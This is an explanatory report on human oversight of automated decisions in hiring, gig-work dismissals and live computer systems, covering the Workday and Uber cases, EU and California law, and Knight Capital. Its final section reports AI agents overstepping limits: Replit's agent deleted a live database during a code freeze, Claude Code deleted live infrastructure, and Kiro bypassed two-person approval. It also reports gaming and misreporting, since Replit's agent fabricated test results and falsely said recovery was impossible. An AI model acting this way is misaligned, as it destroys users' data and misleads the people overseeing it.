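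On 16 May 2025, the judge preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on the age claim, which four other plaintiffs over 40 had joined. People who may have suffered the same harm receive notice of such a case and can choose to join it, and more than 15,000 did. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that the bar for preliminary certification is low and that courts examine the evidence more closely if the defendant later tries to break up the group.

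In June 2026, Lin allowed most of the plaintiffs' added claims to proceed and held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). In September, the plaintiffs asked her to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which could include millions of applicants.

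Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes the new classes, and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, Workday wants the court to dismiss the claims of those who joined it but leave them free to sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Few people could afford an individual lawsuit over a rejected job application.

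Workday might also defeat the age claim without proving anything about its software. According to HR Dive, the company has argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts have held the same. The plaintiffs can't count on federal support either. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, supported Mobley early in the case. But Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered the agency in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still rely on the theory.

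### Does the software reject anyone by itself?

Workday says that it makes no hiring decisions and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". Mobley points to the speed of the rejections, some of which arrived within hours or minutes. A rejection at 1:30 in the morning suggests automation, but not necessarily AI. An employer might have set a simple rule that rejects anyone without a particular licence, or a recruiter might have decided in the afternoon and left the system to send the email later.

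The lawsuit concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job posting. Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest to recruiters. Each customer decides whether to switch these features on and how to configure them, and Workday says most of its customers never used Candidate Skills Match. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, but some use it only for functions such as payroll, so the total is a poor guide to how many applicants its AI has scored.

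Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the great majority of the 15,000 people in the collective. It also says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. A rejection alone is therefore weaker evidence that the software screened someone out, since employers without the features evidently rejected the same people. But the comparison does not show whether the two groups of employers rejected applicants equally often, which one would need to know to measure the software's effect.

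Neither filing gives the number of applicants the software rejected or the number recruiters rejected after reading their applications. As of November 2026, the plaintiffs had alleged automatic rejection on a large scale, Workday had denied it, and the court had made no finding on it.

Both sides' positions depend on what recruiters do with a low score. A recruiter who reads an application and disagrees with its score can overrule it. If she sorts 2,000 applications by score, reads the first 50 and rejects the rest with one click, she has formally made every decision, but the ranking has determined whose applications she read. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 Resume Builder survey in which only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review, but some of the others may read only the top-scoring applications and reject the rest in bulk.

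### How one vendor can shut a person out of many firms

Even careful recruiters cannot correct a screening mistake that removes an applicant before the recruiters see the shortlist, and the same mistake may recur at the next company. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) traced applicants across employers using records from the hiring software company pymetrics. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics agreed in advance that it could not edit or veto the research.

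Pymetrics asks applicants to play 12 or 16 short online games, which are supposed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications did not score high enough to be recommended.

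This process links otherwise unconnected employers. In some cases pymetrics used the same model for different companies, so someone who applied to both would get the same score. The researchers found 42 such models, but few people had applied to two positions that shared one. The more common link was an applicant's game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for any application in the next 330 days.

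Suppose an accountant plays the games one evening while her children keep interrupting her. A bank rejects her, and over the following months an insurer and a manufacturer do too. Each firm has its own model, trained on its own staff, but all three models use her results from that evening. If the models reward similar traits, she did not have three separate chances. Recruiters at each firm would see only one rejection, so they would have no reason to suspect a problem.

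Of the applicants who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation from any of them. The same was true of 4% of those who applied to ten. To judge whether these shares are high, the researchers calculated how often it would happen if the decisions were independent. If position 1 recommends a share s₁ of its applicants, position 2 a share s₂, and so on up to position k, then:

Expected share rejected everywhere = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

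If every position rejected half its applicants independently, about 6% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, and about 0.1% of those who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. The researchers used the positions' actual rejection rates and found that, for every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere they applied than independent decisions would predict.

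For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess of such rejections in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor. The comparison is limited because the economists made their fictitious résumés equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. A weak candidate might be rejected by ten firms even if none of them used pymetrics. The researchers had no independent measure of the applicants' ability, so they could not separate shared mistakes from shared good judgement.

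The researchers tested whether some people would fail every model. They had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through its models, and obtained results for 939 people on 495 models. Everyone passed at least 52, so being rejected everywhere depends partly on where a person applies. But when the researchers limited the simulation to jobs related to those each person had applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. A model's recommendation also only moves an applicant on to a human recruiter.

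These findings concern a minority of applicants, since the average person in the data applied to only 1.24 pymetrics positions. Résumé screening may also work differently from games. The researchers did not see the employers' final decisions. The average position drew 2,404 applications, which they considered too many for people to review, so they think a rejection by pymetrics usually ended the application.

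Theorists had predicted the general problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models firms that choose between an accurate ranking shared with their competitors and their own less accurate judgement. When firms judge separately, one may hire an applicant whom another has underrated, but if the shared ranking underrates her, every firm using it does too. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examines a situation in which employers can also lose, because firms that all pursue the same top candidate make at most one hire between them. Human review may therefore benefit applicants as a group even where recruiters are less accurate than the software, because different recruiters make different mistakes.

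The pymetrics data also contained racial disparities that the company's own published analysis had missed. The EEOC's usual test flags any group selected at less than four fifths of the rate of the most successful group. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from white applicants, a ratio of 90%, which passes. But about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants when the researchers examined each position separately, and those positions had received 26% of Black applicants' applications. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that a model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and reject it for finance jobs, so the average looks balanced. Failing the test can prompt an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. Only about 40% of applicants gave their race.

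### What reviewers do with a biased recommendation

Wilson and colleagues recruited 528 people online in the United States to test whether human reviewers would notice and correct such bias. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Their names and membership of student or cultural associations indicated their race. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth résumé was for a different occupation, which helped disguise the purpose of the experiment and let the researchers check whether participants were paying attention.

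Participants did this four times, for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. The first time they had no help. In the other three rounds they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system, though the researchers had written them. One set was neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased, in random order. The moderate bias either matched or reversed the preferences for white candidates that the team had measured in three real language models. In the severely biased rounds, the recommended candidates were all of one race.

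Because participants had to choose three people, those who avoided the unqualified candidate always picked more from one racial group than the other. The table compares how often they favoured the white candidates with how often the AI did.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
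| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Non-white candidates only | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' preferences were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. They resisted slightly when it was severely biased, but still favoured its preferred group in about 85% to 90% of cases. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than they were without AI. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

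The experiment probably exaggerates how far recruiters would defer to AI. The four real candidates were equally good, so a participant with no reason to prefer either pair could sensibly use the AI's recommendation as a tie-breaker. Participants also earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work and had no stake in who got the job. In 15% of the original rounds they chose the plainly unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended, and the researchers excluded those rounds. Evidence on automation bias among experts suggests that professional recruiters might be more attentive, though many work under similar time pressure.

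A reviewer in this position has little chance of detecting the bias anyway. Every recommended candidate is qualified, so nothing in a single shortlist is wrong. The bias appears only when somebody compares many shortlists, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. An employer can't rely on individual recruiters to catch discrimination by its software, because each recruiter sees too few cases.

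The researchers also tested a remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before reviewing the résumés. The test is a timed sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious associations, in this case between race and social status. Taking it first was associated with a 13% increase in choices that went against racial stereotypes. University of Washington (2025) presents this as a reason for companies to consider including such tests in hiring training. The evidence is weak, because none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The change also did not always help minority candidates. In the comparison of white and Asian candidates, it came from participants choosing Asian candidates less often for low-status jobs.

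### AI interviews with human decisions

People may judge better when AI gives them more information instead of a verdict. Jabarian and Henkel tested this with the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). The experiment covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with the firm's AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters then decided whom to hire based on the interview and a standardised test.

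Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be in the job after 30 days, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would do worse. Because the increases in starting and staying were almost the same, and both were measured across all applicants, the people hired after AI interviews stayed about as reliably as the other hires. The firm filled more jobs from the same pool without an obvious fall in quality, at least over the first month.

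Jabarian and Henkel describe the AI agents as a technology for collecting information. The agents asked the questions and recruiters kept the authority to decide, so this arrangement is close to the first of the four steps of delegation, where AI only advises. The results show that a firm can automate a large part of hiring and still leave people with a real decision to make. They are not evidence that recruiters decide better than AI would, because no group of applicants had AI making the final decision.

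Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews as those conducted by people, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, and technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews. A firm that wanted to save money could also have the AI score the interviews. Its recruiters would then review the AI's recommendations, much as the Washington participants did.

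### When managers overrule a hiring test

Keeping a person in charge can also make hiring worse. The economists Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) that managers who went against a hiring test's recommendations made worse hires on average. This matches the spare-parts experiment, where merchants' overrides reduced profit on average. Managers may mistake an irrelevant impression, such as a firm handshake, for something important that the test missed.

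Research on this question is divided. Bommasani and colleagues cite work, including Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study, suggesting that employers find better or less conventional candidates when they follow hiring algorithms. They also cite a 2024 study by Bursell and Roumbanis, which found that people made more discriminatory decisions with algorithmic recommendations than without them. Both findings can be true, since a test may pick productive employees on average and still treat some groups unfairly.

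A firm that wants to know whether its managers should overrule its software needs evidence about people the software rejected. It usually has none, because it never interviewed them. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage regardless of their scores and see how they fare. This need not take much time. An average pymetrics position had about 1,000 applicants who were not recommended. At the Washington participants' pace of about a minute per résumé, one recruiter could read all of those applicants' résumés in about 17 hours, or a random tenth in less than two.

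## Dismissal by software: Uber drivers and the laws that followed

Companies also use software to decide who should stop working for them. When the ride-hailing company Uber deactivates a driver's account, he can no longer take passengers, so deactivation is much like being dismissed from a job. Uber says its staff review these decisions. Two Dutch courts disagreed about whether that review was real. The same question is still undecided in the UnitedHealth case.

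### From fraud alert to blocked account

*March 2021*, WageIndicator's summary of the first ruling, describes the procedure as Uber presented it. The company's risk team for Europe, the Middle East and Africa used software to detect possible fraud by drivers. Two team members then had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, adds that the software applied dozens of rules and that the employees followed set protocols.

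The driver saw none of this. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, he received a notice saying Uber had deactivated his account because he had broken his contract by committing fraud. Nobody at Uber spoke to him personally. Uber said the decisions were final.

Two reviewers can catch more errors than one. If each independently caught half of the false alerts, together they would catch three quarters. But two people who read the same alert and follow the same protocol are likely to miss the same errors. Suppose a driver takes a long detour around a closed road and the software flags it as an attempt to inflate the fare. Neither reviewer can learn about the closure from the fare and the route alone, so both may confirm the fraud in good faith.

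According to UNLEASH (2021), Uber told a British broadcaster in 2021 that it never deactivated an account without a human examining the algorithm's decision. The company described "manual reviews by our specialist team".

### Why the appeal court called the review symbolic

The drivers sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. They relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which restricts when software alone can make decisions with serious consequences. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that the dispute over the deactivations was mostly about whether Uber's decisions were "solely" automated. If Uber's two employees had really made the decisions, the restriction did not apply.

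European data protection regulators had already issued guidelines on this point. Under their test, as Metikoš (2023) summarises it in the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a person's involvement counts only if it is more than symbolic and comes from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision. The test resembles the distinction between effective and nominal oversight.

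In March 2021 the lower court accepted that Uber's employees had made the decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023, in one of three linked judgments on Uber and its competitor Ola Cabs. The appeal court wrote that the human review was "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner, 2023).

Uber's evidence mainly described its procedure. According to the drivers' account in the AI Incident Database, the reviewers worked remotely from an office in Krakow and gave the drivers no chance to be heard, and Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear. Uber failed to show that looking at the files amounted to a real decision, so the court did not have to find that nobody had looked at them.

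These failings correspond to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Uber's employees apparently had the power to stop a deactivation, since two employees had to agree to it. But a reviewer who never hears from the driver may not know enough to use that power well. And if the company will not explain what skills the reviewer has, outsiders have no reason to assume they are sufficient.

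The drivers did not win on every point. In the deactivation case, the court ruled in favor of three of the four drivers, according to BDK Advokati. Metikoš notes that across the three cases, the court granted most requests for information but refused one driver's. The rulings therefore do not establish that human review at Uber was always a formality.

### What Uber and Ola had to disclose

Besides asking about the deactivations, the drivers wanted to know how the companies' software managed their daily work. They asked Uber how it matched drivers with passengers and calculated fares, and they asked both companies about fraud scores. They also asked Ola for their "earning profile", according to WageIndicator.

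The court required Uber and Ola to disclose the factors behind the automated decisions and, at an aggregate level, the weight of each. The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. The companies objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The court replied that protecting those secrets did not justify withholding everything, since the companies could give a partial account.

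Such an explanation could help the driver who took the detour challenge his dismissal. An accusation of fraud alone gives him nothing specific to answer, but if Uber tells him that the length of his route weighed heavily in the decision, he can produce evidence of the road closure.

Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in the case of two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the UK, plus €4,000 for each additional day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Personnel Today reports that Uber had again argued that it needed to protect trade secrets and that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

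The court held that drivers have this right to an explanation only when a decision is solely automated. A company that can prove a person really decided does not have to explain the decision, even if that person relied heavily on a score. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a human formally makes. The Austrian data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020, when it granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

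### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €825 million over account deactivations in Europe between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with a French complaint. More than 170 drivers had supported it, according to *Automated decisions*, a statement by CNIL, France's data protection regulator.

Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, such as those who appeared to take unnecessary detours or accept trips they did not intend to complete. The regulator also concluded that computers had permanently deactivated some drivers with low customer ratings. Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says the suspensions were usually brief, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

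Even a brief suspension cuts off a driver's income before anyone has considered the case. Uber said that it reviewed permanent deactivations, but drivers could still have lacked human protection when they were first suspended.

Uber called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it is a poor measure of how many people the two practices affected. Uber has appealed. The regulator says the company has since stopped the practices, according to GRC Report.

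### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024. It covers work organised through digital platforms, including deliveries, ride-hailing, cleaning, care and translation. The European Commission estimates that about 43 million people in the EU do such work.

The directive presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls her, unless the platform proves otherwise. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that automated monitoring and decision-making are among those facts, so a contract that calls her self-employed carries little weight if an app is effectively managing her.

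The other part, on algorithmic management, requires platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them and make decisions about them. Workers can obtain human review of significant decisions and contest those that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) describes the directive as banning "firing by algorithm". Under the directive's text, a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Because the rule includes suspensions, it would cover Uber's temporary blocks as well as its permanent ones.

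The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee these systems. These people must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. This protection addresses a problem also seen with Amazon's buyers and UnitedHealthcare's reviewers, whose employers reportedly gave them reasons not to disagree with the software.

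EU directives generally need national legislation to take full effect. Only four of the 27 member states (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), which cites the news site EUobserver. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. In late November, eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft.

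The Commission can take governments that delay to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. The laws those governments eventually pass may also be weak. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, told EUobserver that the Czech Republic might use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to reduce protections elsewhere in its labour law.

### California's law on firing and discipline

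California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. He had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on firms using even harmless tools, according to Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*.

The new law covers employees of private companies and public bodies but not independent contractors, so it does not protect Uber drivers who work as contractors. An earlier version would have included contractors and gig platforms, but legislators changed "worker" to "employee" and removed most references to "deactivation", as the marked-up drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. Unionised employees can lose the law's protection if their collective agreement explicitly waives it and provides its own safeguards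 against algorithmic management.

Under the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision using either the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, examples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

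When the employer informs the employee of a decision that relied primarily on the software, it must also give her a separate written notice. The notice must state that the employer relied on the software, that a human corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. She can then request a meaningful description of her own data that the system used.

The law does not define "primarily relies". According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), lawyers will probably contest the phrase in court. A manager who receives an employee's low productivity score and then writes a paragraph about the employee's attitude could claim that the score was only one consideration. If a court agreed, the employer would have no duty to corroborate the score or send the notice.

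### A reviewer who approves everything

Neither law sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of decisions that reviewers must reverse. A low reversal rate proves little by itself, so identifying reviewers who don't check the decisions means examining what they looked at and whether they missed mistakes.

California's law lets reviewers rely on the data that produced the output as well as on other evidence, although TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) says that they must bring their own. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), software reads an employee's timecards and reports chronic absenteeism. A reviewer who opens her personnel file discovers that she was on protected leave, so the employer may not use the finding. If the reviewer only rereads the timecards, they will show the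 same absences, and the reviewer could claim to have corroborated the finding.

An earlier draft of the law might have prevented this. In June 2026 the bill still required the reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation", according to a California Legislature committee analysis. The final law requires the reviewer only to corroborate the decision.

The burden of proof partly makes up for the weaker wording. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to discipline an employee, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system, or that it followed the rules on review and notice. An employer with no record beyond a click might struggle to prove this, as Uber did in Amsterdam. But legislators removed employees' right to sue under the new law, so only the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can bring such a case.

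The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes an hour of a manager's time at $50, and the penalty is the only other cost, skipping the review would save an employer money on average whenever the chance of a penalty is below 10%. Courts can also award punitive damages and lawyers' fees, which would make a large case much more expensive.

The European directive is more likely to catch such a reviewer, because a platform could violate it by giving her too little training or authority, even if she signs every decision. Courts applying it might also follow the Amsterdam judges and examine whether she really reviewed the decisions, although that ruling interpreted a different law. A reviewer with the required training and authority could still approve everything out of habit or automation bias. Even with a union's support, the Amsterdam drivers did not get a finding that the review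 was symbolic until 2023.

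## Live computer systems: Knight Capital and the AI agents of 2025 and 2026

A patient can appeal a denied claim, and Uber can restore a blocked account, even if neither undoes all the harm. But software connected to a stock exchange or a company's live database can do most of its damage before anyone works out what is wrong. The people in charge may be unable to stop it in time, even with full authority to do so. The best-documented example, Knight Capital in 2012, involved no AI.

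### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs flooded the market with unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The trouble began with an old piece of code, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

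Knight used a router called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg would keep sending orders without end if anything activated it.

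The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new programme for retail investors on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote code to take part. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and Knight's programmers reused the flag (an on-off setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. The firm began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to do so.

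At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff generally didn't review them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders after it had bought or sold everything the customers wanted. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second.

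Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was understandable on the day the code went live, but it made the problem worse because new orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time the router stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Other investors paid or received distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

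### A limit outside the program

When the market opened, senior employees at Knight saw a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. These employees were on the loop, but Knight had given them a poor monitoring tool. It sent no alerts and did not show each account's limits, so users had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy, and its figures that morning were inaccurate.

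The account did have a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. A rough calculation shows how much a working limit might have saved. The router's unwanted positions grew at an average rate of:

($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

The table assumes that the positions grew steadily and that Knight would have lost the same share of a smaller position. The $2 million limit is Knight's own, and the two larger ones are hypothetical.

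| Total position at which orders stop | Time to reach it | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | Just under 7 minutes | $69 million |
| No automatic limit (what happened) | 45 minutes | $460 million |

Even a high limit would have prevented most of the loss, though a very low one would have interrupted legitimate business at a firm of Knight's size. The limit had to sit outside the router, because the fault was inside it and the router had no working count of its own trades. Knight already knew how to build such controls, because one of its trading groups automatically shut down certain strategies when they lost too much money.

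Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and had not told its technology staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Staff spent the 45 minutes diagnosing the fault, when they could have cut the connection much faster. Disconnecting the router would probably have disrupted customers' orders too, so an employee without clear instructions had some reason to hesitate. A rule to stop first and investigate afterwards would have removed that hesitation.

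Knight's chief executive signed an annual certification of the firm's risk controls in March 2012, after eight senior employees had signed their own. All of them believed that Knight complied with the rules, but the reviews they relied on had never considered what would happen if the router failed. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks generated prices from leftover test data and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

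Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013). The penalty was small compared with the trading loss. In the SEC's view, a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

### Replit and the code freeze

Knight's router repeated one fixed mistake, but an AI agent chooses its own steps, so its developers cannot test in advance everything it might do. The limits on what the agent can access therefore matter even more than they did at Knight.

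In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service that creates software from users' descriptions. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post quoting an interview with Replit's chief executive, reports that Lemkin had worked with Replit's AI agent for nine days and kept the application's data in a Replit database. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

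Lemkin had not approved the deletion. SFist (2025) reports that he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". This nominally put a human in the loop, but the approval requirement was only an instruction, and the agent could still alter the database without Lemkin's approval. In the earlier bank example, this would be like telling the software to wait for the loan officer's signature while leaving it able to post the refusal without it.

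Afterwards, Lemkin published screenshots in which the agent described a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". Such statements are poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model generates explanations in the same way as any other text, whether or not they are accurate. The agent had also produced fabricated test results and fake data, and it wrongly stated that nobody could reverse the deletion, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*. The Stack points out that Replit's own user instructions described a rollback feature that restored earlier versions, including the database.

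Replit recovered the data, so the lasting loss was small. But for a time Lemkin evidently believed the agent's claim that recovery was impossible. He was relying on the system that had caused the damage to assess it. Knight's managers would have been in a similar position if their only figures had come from the router.

The company did not dispute the main facts. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, refunded Lemkin and conceded that such a deletion "should never be possible", according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs. He promised to separate the agent from live systems. That is a stronger safeguard than another instruction to ask first, because it works even if the agent ignores the user's instructions.

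### The approval Alexey Grigorev gave up

The most detailed account of an agent failure in 2026 comes from the engineer who caused it. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to update a new website. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Grigorev realised partway through that the agent was destroying the live site. The agent deleted the network, the services and a database with years of course data.

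Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the software could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and a routine clean-up deleted the live system. Grigorev had let the agent plan and carry out the changes from start to finish. He later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that this had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

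Users can require Claude Code to ask permission before certain actions, but some programmers prefer fewer interruptions to save time. Grigorev gave up the approval step himself, unlike the user in the Replit case. An approval request might have saved his database if it had named what the agent was about to delete. It might also have failed, because he was expecting a deletion and could easily have mistaken the request for the clean-up he wanted.

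Grigorev eventually restored the data with help from support staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. He has not disputed his part in the failure and has urged other programmers to build safeguards into their work. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when Nolan's article appeared. The case rests mainly on Grigorev's own account, but he had little to gain from a story in which he was at fault.

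### Amazon's cloud outage

Large companies usually do not let one engineer approve everything alone. According to Gizmodo, Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, normally needed two people to approve its proposed changes before it could proceed.

In mid-December 2025, AWS nevertheless suffered a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro make changes, four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times*. According to their account, as reported by The Decoder, the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which the service was running. The engineer working with Kiro reportedly had broader permissions than usual, so the changes went ahead without the two approvals.

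Amazon accepts that the interruption happened but disputes the explanation. It blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also describes the event as extremely limited. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the problem.

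The two explanations are more compatible than Amazon's statement implies. The access settings were at fault, since a person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment. But those settings also let Kiro's plan bypass the two-person rule, which existed to catch a bad plan before it was carried out. The more important disagreement is about intent. In Amazon's account, someone configured a role wrongly and nobody chose to remove the check. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the AI agent resolve the issue "without intervention", and called the outages "entirely foreseeable". If that is right, the engineers knew that nobody was checking the agent's plan.

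That employee mentioned at least two outages, the other reportedly involving a different Amazon tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". An internal failure could fit both statements.

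Amazon called the December interruption an ordinary access error, but it responded with further safeguards, including a requirement that a second person review access to live systems.

### The outages on Amazon's shopping site

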